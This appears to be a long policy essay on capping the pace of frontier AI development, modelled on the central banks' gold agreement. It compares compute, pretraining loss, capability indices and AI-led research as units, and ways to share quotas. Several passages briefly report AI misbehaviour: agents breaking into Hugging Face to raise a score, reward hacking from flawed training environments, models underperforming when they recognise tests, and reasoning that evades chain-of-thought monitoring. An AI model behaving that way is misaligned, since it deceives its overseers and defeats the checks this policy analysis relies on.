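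Legislation is slow and may never come. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the president could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, so California or New York could act first.

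### Whom a cap would protect

Competition law mainly protects buyers, and the buyers of AI are not the only people at risk. A subscriber may want the most capable model as soon as possible, while people who have never used it share the danger if it escapes. No single company can remove that danger by slowing down, and customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. This is the case for treating a safety cap differently from a cartel. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), though a critic, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm from AI more likely, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

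Others see mainly self-interest. Lowe Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". A joint slowdown could be profitable for the leading companies. They would keep their positions while spending less on the next model, and new competitors would have to pay for audits that an established company can easily afford.

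Both accounts can be true of the same cap, since the gold agreement calmed the market and also raised the value of its signatories' reserves. The charge of moat-digging fits the broad exemption quite well, because the companies would write their own terms, but it fits Amodei's legislation less well. He would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and he says that complying with the rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits, a protection that a company seeking shelter would normally request. A threshold at the frontier would also stop the leading developer first and let the others catch up, though a small company might then be unable to afford the safety requirements for going further.

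## Choosing what to count

The drafters of the Washington Agreement hardly had to think about units. A tonne of gold is the same in Zurich as in Lisbon, and the same in 2004 as in 1999. Anyone with a scale and a purity test can check it. Tonnes also tracked what worried the market, because more tonnes sold meant more supply. (Old bars are a little less pure than new ones, but traders just count the gold inside them.)

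A unit for an AI cap should pass the same tests, but no candidate so far passes them all. The unit should mean the same thing for every developer and in every year, and it should rise and fall with the danger. Outsiders should be able to measure it, and it should be hard for developers to manipulate.

### Training compute

Training compute looks most like gold. It is a count of arithmetic operations, which a developer cannot perform without many chips and a lot of electricity. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use it to define a frontier model, both with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

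A fixed limit on training operations would allow more capable models each year as researchers find better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, rises about sixfold a year. Suppose developers agree to use no more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. The table shows what that limit would allow as methods improve, and how low it would have to go to hold capability at its starting level.

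| Years after signing | What 10²⁶ operations achieve, in operations at the original efficiency | Cap that would hold capability level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If efficiency multiplies by g each year, the cap after t years has to be 10²⁶/gᵗ. If g is 6, the cap has to fall by about 14 percent a month, or by half every four to five months. A 400-tonne gold ceiling that loosened at the same rate would have allowed the equivalent of 14,400 tonnes after two years, more than two fifths of all the gold in central banks.

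Signatories could write a schedule of cuts in advance, but they would have to guess g. If they planned for efficiency to rise sixfold a year and it rose tenfold, a model at the cap after two years would match one built with 2.8 times the original compute. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, the model would match one built with a quarter of the original compute, and developers could not rebuild the models they were already selling. Efficiency also differs between companies, so equal quotas would favour the developer with the best methods, which has a strong reason to keep them secret.

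Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train than the legal threshold of 10²⁶. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single run, even if nothing restricted the pace of its research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a legal threshold of 10²⁵. At a rate of sixfold a year, this tenfold cut would make up for about 15 months of progress.

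Outsiders can't easily check the count either. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that people often overestimate how much compute the company's models need, 机器之心 reported. A supplier knows how many chips it sold but not which models they were used for. A developer could also lower the official figure without lying, for example by having an existing model write training text for the new one and counting only the operations in the new model's own run.

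A broader cap would cover all the compute that a company spends on capabilities research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. Limiting the total would slow the search for better methods as well as the final run. Zach Stein-Perlman favours this approach in a LessWrong comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He argues that a pacing agreement has to limit AI research itself, because otherwise algorithmic progress would continue to accumulate. Efficiency would still rise under such a cap, though more slowly, and nobody has measured the difference. The signatories would also have to separate research from serving customers, which can use the same chips.

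### Pretraining loss and OpenAI's common limits

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. For a test passage of N tokens (words or word fragments), the loss is the average of −ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came i-th. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, would be 2, meaning the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely words. Researchers often call the loss "log-perplexity".

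On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued for making loss a shared measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly a way of harnessing one simple process, training a program to predict a huge body of text. Better prediction, which lowers loss, should therefore improve a wide range of abilities, including some that nobody thought to test. Loss also doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

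GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." He also expects models in that range to be better at noticing when they are being tested and harder to audit with current methods.

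He proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate such models and have critics attack each model's safety case, the developer's argument that it is safe, by the time the model is first in use. Developers would also adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. They would then move to a next limit, with its own milestone.

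The proposal does not specify the first limit. If it were a loss of 0.70, OpenAI might reach it very soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a model at 0.732 is about eleven weeks from 0.70 and four months from 0.68. These estimates are rough because the recent line rests on a few models over less than a year.

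Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and newer models train on more code. OpenAI admits that the sample is small.

Loss is harder to compare between companies than between one company's models, because developers split text into tokens differently. Anthropic's tokens are shorter. Suppose two models have the same total loss on a passage, with −ln p summing to 1,000. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 1.00 per token, and one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.77. Davidmanheim pointed out that a naive limit would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they are.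 Dividing by characters instead of tokens, and testing every company's models on the same text, would fix this. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy and that they had not made a specific proposal yet.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses too. They run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. The two companies' figures are on different scales, since a shared scale would rank Claude 1 above GPT-6.2 Astra, and nobody thinks it is better.

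Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it to set a limit. His main evidence is a comparison of loss with a capability score, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The figures come from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
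| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, o1 and o3, to work through a problem at length before answering. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss also changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training.

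In 2026, however, the two measures moved together more closely. Seven Claude models from that year, three of them unreleased, have both figures, and only one is out of order. That model, an internal one from August, has a slightly lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. The best internal model, from November, has the lowest loss, at 0.225, and the highest score, at 186.3. Loss may be a better guide now than it was when reasoning models were new, but it would probably become less reliable if a cap gave developers a reason to look for gains elsewhere.

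In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, estimated how large those gains can be. He studied 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and used a linear regression to predict each model's score on the capability index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The uncertainty range for that percentage is 35 to 75 percent.

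If the same holds at the frontier, a cap on loss would stretch a year's progress to about 23 months at most. Ivanov isn't sure it does hold there, and his models come from a period when nobody had capped loss, so developers had not yet put all their effort into the alternatives.

Kaplan also objects that developers could make loss look worse while sacrificing almost nothing, because customers pay for a useful model and don't care about its loss. A developer could change how it shrinks the updates to the model at the end of pretraining, or train the model to do something other than predict the next token, and then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. Making a model look weaker on a broad set of benchmarks would hurt the developer more, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

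A model can have a high loss and still be capable. In an extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, though it might be brilliant otherwise. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and concede that anyone would notice it. They worry more about subtler versions, and about changes that also have an honest purpose. Auditors could read the training code and data, or briefly train a model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. Even when nobody cheats, perplexity can be an unsuitable basis for choosing between models, as Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*.

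Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining alone might make models more dangerous, because developers would apply intense reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns its scores, and a flaw in one of them can teach a model to raise its score by bad means. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to raise a score. Anthropic ran an automated alignment audit on four of its models, in which a lower number means less misbehaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, got 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 got 3.10, Opus 5.5 got 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, got 2.67.

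This is the weakest part of Kaplan's case, and he calls the evidence preliminary. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. Stronger pretraining could also make models harder to monitor. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing anything out. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

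His evidence on reinforcement learning is much stronger, since the most striking part uses OpenAI's own losses. But Pachocki had already named advances outside pretraining as a difficulty, along with comparing companies, relating loss to practical tests, and not knowing how low loss can go. Pachocki had also written "and other measurements", so the two men disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss relative to the other measurements.

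### A capability index

Kaplan wants to give more weight to scores like those in the table. The public version is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It works on the principle that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D, roughly as

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates C, D and a for all models and benchmarks together, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. The scale itself is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

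An index covers the whole of training, so a developer cannot escape it by moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It also makes the speed of progress easy to express. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Signatories who wanted to halve the pace could limit the rise to 7 points a year.

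Unlike the weight of a gold bar, an unchanged model's score can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds other models or benchmarks. Signatories would have to freeze one version of the index, and the best models would then saturate its benchmarks within a few years. A limit on the general index could also miss a model that specialises in a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, but has a low overall score. Epoch AI publishes a separate cyber index, which would help with that case.

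A cap would also give developers near it a reason to understate their models' abilities, whereas they now have a reason to inflate scores by training for the benchmarks. A developer could test its model with little time to think or without its usual software tools. A model that recognises a test might underperform without being told to. Scores also come late, because a developer learns them only when the model is nearly finished. A forecast from pretraining loss would give an earlier warning, which is a good reason to keep both the score and the forecast.

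The two companies' preferences are not obviously self-serving here. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's version and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, so a limit on released models would stop Anthropic first. (Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in public ones, and it has no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.)

### The share of AI research done by AI

Recursive self-improvement is the danger both companies most want to avoid, so one could try to measure it directly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents that work on the company's systems, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August,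 up from under 1 percent in February.

This measure comes closest to the feared process, but it is also the hardest to count the way gold is counted in tonnes. Only the developer can see who did what, and somebody has to judge who "led" a piece of work. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to judge this. A company near a limit could have an employee approve each of its AI's ideas and call the employee the leader.

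A share can also fall without research slowing down. If AI does 26 of 100 units of work, and the company hires enough people to do 30 more, AI's share drops to 20 percent while research speeds up. Once the share reaches 100 percent it can't rise further, though the research can still get faster. The measure also wouldn't capture misuse, since a model that has never done any research might still help a customer build a weapon.

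The Washington think tank IFP treats AI research as a trigger for action instead of a quantity to cap. Under its definition of pacing, policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Crossing a threshold would bring incentives to move compute and talent elsewhere, for example into running existing models for more people. A trigger can be less precise than a quota because it only has to identify a dangerous level, not divide a total among companies. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks AI's role in developing new models and people's ability to monitor them deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

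### Compute for deployment

A cap on deployment would limit the computing power used to run finished models. Data centres use a lot of electricity and cloud companies bill for computing, so outsiders could estimate the total, but they could hardly tell what the computers were doing.

A cap set in this unit also loosens with time. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. To keep the amount of work level, signatories would have to cut the cap by about 43 percent a year. That is slower than the 83 percent a training cap would need, but much faster than any change in the gold ceilings.

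A developer could get round a cap on deployment compute by classifying internal use as research. Total compute is also a poor measure of danger, since a million routine conversations might use more than a group of agents attacking a company's servers. The cap would be more useful against harms that grow with volume, such as automated fraud.

### Releases and waiting times

Anyone who reads the news can count releases. A limit of, say, two new frontier models a year per developer would need no technical definition of capability, and no outsider would have to enter a laboratory. But developers would save up improvements and release them in larger steps, and they would argue over whether an update was a new model.

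Counting releases would also leave out models that are still internal. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, practically the same as that of Fable 5.2, which customers received only later. A company under a release cap could keep using such models to build the next ones, and the public would know less about its progress.

A waiting time is measured in days instead of models, and a day, like a tonne, is the same for everyone in every year. Amodei's proposed speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations. If a new generation takes 120 days to develop and work on the next one stops during a 60-day wait, progress runs at 120/180, or two thirds, of its speed without the wait. If AI shortens development to 30 days, the same wait reduces that fraction to 30/90, or one third.

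So as research gets faster, a fixed waiting time becomes stricter and a fixed compute cap becomes looser. The real slowdown would be smaller than in this example, because staff could keep working with the previous model while they waited. A developer could also avoid the wait by improving one model continuously and never declaring a new one, so the rule would have to define "new", perhaps as a certain rise in the capability score since the last wait.

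### Closing the ways round a cap

The central banks faced a milder version of this problem, because more lending could have undone a ceiling on sales. In their clause on lending and derivatives, they promised only not to increase their lending, so they did not have to work out how much lending was safe.

An AI cap would need the same kind of clause, with more routes to close.

| If signatories limit | Effort can move to | A clause that would help |
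|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Better methods, synthetic data | A ceiling on all compute for capabilities research |
| Pretraining loss | Reinforcement learning | A limit on the finished model's capability score |
| General capability score | Specialised models | Separate limits for cyber and biological skills |
| Compute for customers | Internal use | One total for both |
| Number of releases | Stronger internal models | A waiting time that starts when training ends |

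The most direct copy of the lending clause would combine a limit on loss with a freeze on reinforcement learning compute. It would be simple to write but would work less well than it did for gold, because a borrowed tonne adds as much gold to the market as a sold one, while the stages of AI training have no fixed exchange rate. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would correspond to a fall in loss of about 0.06, or two fifths of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. But the rate is not stable, as METR noted that OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 without a similar acceleration in its capability scores. A freeze on reinforcement learning compute would also become less restrictive as methods improved.

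Nearly all of these clauses would still let researchers work out how to train a stronger model, even though they may not train it. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that a developer has discovered but not used. A company that left the agreement could use these methods to catch up very quickly, and a thief could pass them to someone who had never joined. The gold market also had an overhang, the 33,000 tonnes that traders feared might follow each sale onto the market. That stock stayed roughly constant for twenty years, whereas unused methods would accumulate for as long as the cap lasted, by a factor of 36 in two years if research continued at its present rate.

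Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss as part of a wider set of limits, because even a temporary delay gives safety work more time. They would much prefer limits that also restricted algorithmic progress. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that does research better than people. If so, a cap on loss alone would be too late to prevent what its supporters fear most.

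Kaplan proposes combining several measures. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up research and how much people still take part in it. Embedded evaluators would test internal models, and developers would wait some days before using a new one for capabilities research. He does not attach numbers to any of these, so the proposal is not yet a cap.

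If signatories wanted binding numbers soon, the best candidates would be a ceiling on compute for capabilities research and a waiting time between model generations. They can count both without agreeing on what intelligence is, and the waiting time tightens when the compute ceiling loosens. Loss and capability scores would work better as triggers for new negotiations, because an error of a few points would be acceptable in a trigger but not in a quota.

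## Deciding who signs and how the ceiling is shared

A ceiling restrains only those who accept it. The gold agreement worked with signatories that held about half of the world's official gold, but a cap on AI output would probably need more than half of the frontier developers to sign.

### Gold holders outside the agreement

Sources differ slightly on the signatories' share of official gold. The BIS put it at 47.6 percent for 1999, the World Gold Council's *The Central Bank’s Gold Agreement* at about 50, and The Northern Miner at about 45 for early 2004. Most of the drop between 1999 and 2004 came from the signatories' gold sales.

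Outsiders therefore held about half of the gold, and the gold price had just risen by a quarter. Outsiders often respond to an output cap by selling more. For example, oil companies outside OPEC tend to pump more when OPEC's cuts raise the price.

Most of the gold outside the agreement belonged to holders with their own reasons to keep it. The United States had about 8,100 tonnes, a quarter of the official total. If it had sold 100 tonnes and lowered the price by 2 percent, the 8,000 tonnes it kept would have lost 160 tonnes' worth of value, more than the sale raised. The IMF needed 85 percent of its members' votes to sell gold, and the United States had enough votes to block a sale. Japan had 3 percent of official gold, a tiny amount compared with its foreign currency holdings, so selling would hardly have changed its reserves.

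The remaining 16 percent, about 5,000 tonnes, belonged to dozens of countries that had not agreed to limit their sales. If they had sold a tenth of it each year, they would have sold more than the signatories' annual ceiling. Canada kept selling, but it had only a few dozen tonnes left. Others, including Russia and China, later bought a great deal. The higher price also weakened one motive for selling, the fear of a further fall.

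Britain left the agreement in 2004 without disturbing the market. It had finished its auctions two years earlier and had 313 tonnes left, about 1 percent of official gold. A Treasury minister, Ruth Kelly, gave traders most of the assurance that Britain's signature would have provided by telling Parliament that the government had no plans to sell and would announce any change publicly.

### Which developers a cap would need

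Gold sales add up, so each tonne that a central bank keeps is a tonne off the market, whatever the others do. The arrival of a dangerous AI model depends mostly on the fastest developer. If four of the five leading developers slow down and the fifth does not, the danger arrives when the fifth gets there. (Harms that grow with volume behave more like gold sales, so a cap on deployment could reduce them even if some developers stayed out.)

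In the United States, a cap would need at least Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and probably Meta. These companies are so closely matched that leaving out any one of the leaders would limit the gain to a few months. Nvidia differs because it sells chips to both signatories and outsiders. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, its chief executive spoke against pacing two days before Amodei's first essay.

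The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security gives some idea of who will sign what. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies.

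Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed in Paris, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Some Paris signatories are far from the frontier of general-purpose AI, such as Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters.

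Signing required little of these companies, since the Paris Call sets no common limit on risk or output. The developers that signed do promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. A developer would need such a mechanism to obey a cap, so this part of the declaration could be useful later.

Chinese developers signed neither document. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capability at 4 to 8 months, and Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, writes that it is rarely more than 6 to 12. But Chinese developers make part of their progress by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and by using methods that Americans discovered. The project estimates that if American developers halted, Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up. In this respect AI is an easier case than gold, because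 gold holders outside the agreement did not need the signatories' help to sell.

The project estimates that pacing within the United States could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. One employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". China would need some trust in American motives to take part. Anthropic called for a joint slowdown in June, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The two governments have at least begun to talk, and Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

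Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone with enough computers can run and alter a copy. A central bank can sell a gold bar only once, but a million people can download the same model, and a quota on the developer's own computers would not cover those copies. Users can also remove safeguards through abliteration, a technique that disables the internal pattern behind a model's refusals. In the Paris Call, developers acknowledge this risk but want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development, and they disagree on how to do both. A cap would have to apply before publication, either to training or to the decision to release. Open-weight developers well behind the frontier might sign readily, because the cap would affect them only as they caught up.

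### What Anthropic's delay achieves

Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

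The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with its model of AI progress. According to Lifland, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is this small because the project assumes that only the pretraining run stops. Researchers keep experimenting with help from existing models, and by January they have better methods. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 23 percent more out of each operation. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. Suppose this model would have made research 6 percent faster than the current one does. Getting it 42 days late then sets research back by about 2.5 days. This calculation is much simpler than the project's own, but it shows how a six-week delay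 can lose only a few days of progress.

The answer depends on the assumptions. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for a developer that stops making its training runs larger for a while. It might later catch up to where it would have been without the pause, or it might resume at its old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. For Anthropic, the lasting delay would be zero in the first case and 42 days in the second. AI Impacts expects the result to fall somewhere in between but does not know where. The AI Futures Project's estimate is very close to zero.

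*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives computing power a larger role. In its model, researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. If compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast. The paper assumes no software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own methods quickly without more hardware. Even under this assumption, Anthropic's delay might achieve little, because it postpones one use of compute without slowing the growth of total compute.

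The AI Futures Project's results also depend heavily on how it builds its model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), improvements to the model since April 2025 moved the project's median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence about AI did. A figure of 2 to 3 days is therefore imprecise, and the model is probably more useful for comparing one measure with another.

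Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research does better in that comparison. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about 2 weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait achieves more than the pretraining delay because it keeps researchers from using each new model at first, although they can still use the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

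If OpenAI or Google would have reached dangerous capabilities before Anthropic anyway, the pretraining delay postpones that date only to the extent that rivals learn from Anthropic's models. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training regardless.

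A delay by one company could still be worthwhile if others followed. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* for a pause in which one developer stops its frontier training runs, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals do not pause too. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition. But Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

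Amodei also hopes to influence rivals by example, an approach he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that demand little of a company. Giving up weeks of progress is a much bigger sacrifice, and it would do little for recruitment if the best researchers wanted to work on the most advanced models.

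### How the central banks divided the tonnes

None of the four joint statements gives any signatory a quota, and the signatories never published a full list of quotas. Outsiders know about them mostly from individual central banks' announcements and sales figures.

Switzerland's expected sales of 1,170 tonnes took up 58.5 percent of the first ceiling, although it had started with only about a sixth of the signatories' gold. Italy held almost as much gold and sold none. The signatories divided the ceiling according to existing sales plans, which was easy to agree on because most of them had no plans to sell and so did not need a share.

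Signatories had individual quotas within the published total. The Dutch central bank had reserved 95 tonnes for the last year of the first agreement, and Germany sought 600 tonnes under the second, almost a quarter of the ceiling. Germany had sold only about 29 tonnes under the first, mainly as coins. It probably wanted to keep the option of selling more, and a quota had no downside for it.

Germany then sold almost none of its share, and other banks may have used some of it. Spread evenly over five years, the share would have been 120 tonnes a year, leaving 380 for the other banks. But the group sold 497 tonnes in the first year, with hardly any from Germany. Either Germany let others use its share that year, or the signatories had scheduled its sales for later years. Switzerland also fit 250 tonnes of new sales under the ceiling, which it announced in 2007, three years after the signatories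 had set the limit.

The signatories published no rules for such transfers, so it is unclear whether a bank needed the others' consent or gave anything in return. Over the whole period, the other signatories sold about 1,850 tonnes, less than the 1,900 tonnes they would have been allowed without Germany's share. Any transfers therefore changed the timing of sales more than the total.

Britain used its share early and left at the first renewal, which did no harm because it didn't want to sell more. An AI developer could use most of a five-year quota in the first two years and then leave to train without a limit, so a cap on AI would need annual or shorter quotas.

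### Four ways to divide an AI ceiling

AI developers would find it harder to share a ceiling, since nearly all of them want to do more. Suppose four developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, together used 100 units of compute for capabilities research last year and want 200 next year, but agree to stay at 100. The table compares three ways to divide that ceiling, along with a common limit per model, which needs no division.

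| Units of research compute | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used last year | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Wanted next year | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| Equal shares of 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 95 |
| Shares by past output | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Auction at $10 million a unit | 55 | 15 | 28 | 2 | 100 |
| No model above 20 units | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 200 |

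Equal shares help the smaller developers most. Dogwood gets all it wants and leaves 5 units unused, while Alder has to halve its research. Alder would probably refuse to sign, and a cap can't work without the leading developer. Equal shares also reward a company for splitting in two.

If shares are based on past output, no developer has to cut back, but the smaller ones can't catch up. Alder keeps ten times as much compute as Dogwood for as long as the cap lasts, and Dogwood may decide it would do better outside the agreement. Developers that expect the cap would also use more compute beforehand to earn a bigger share. To prevent this, the signatories could base the shares on a year before the negotiations began.

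In an auction, the price rises until the four developers want only 100 units between them, which here happens at $10 million. Cedar, a well-funded challenger, nearly doubles its research, while Birch has to halve its own. The auction favours whoever has the most money, which has little to do with who is most careful.

The developers pay $1 billion in all, so it matters who receives the money. If the four split it equally, each gets $250 million back. Alder then pays a net $300 million and Cedar $30 million, while Birch gains $100 million and Dogwood $230 million. Equal shares that developers could trade at $10 million a unit would lead to the same result, with Alder buying 30 units and Cedar 3, while Birch sold 10 and Dogwood 23. Trading would make equal shares easier for Alder to accept, but it would also put Dogwood's 5 idle units to use. If a signatory has a share it does not want, as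 Germany did, a ban on transfers makes the cap stricter.

Under a common limit per model, all four can still use as much compute as they planned, but none may put more than 20 units into one model. Alder can no longer train a larger model than Dogwood, which has enough compute to reach the limit. But Alder can train four models of that size while Dogwood trains one, and it learns more from the extra attempts. Total research doubles, so methods keep improving and each 20-unit model is more capable than the last. OpenAI's proposal for common limits has the same form, though it would set the limit by pretraining loss instead of compute.

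A related option is to limit each company's capabilities research to a percentage of its own compute. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to run models for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. Because the same percentages apply to every company, no one has to negotiate quotas. However, this option sets no ceiling on the total amount of capabilities research, since a developer that doubled its data centres could also double its research.

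Now suppose that a fifth developer, Elm, enters the market and wants 20 units:

- With equal shares, every quota falls from 25 to 20 units. Elm gets what it wants at the expense of Alder, Birch and Cedar.
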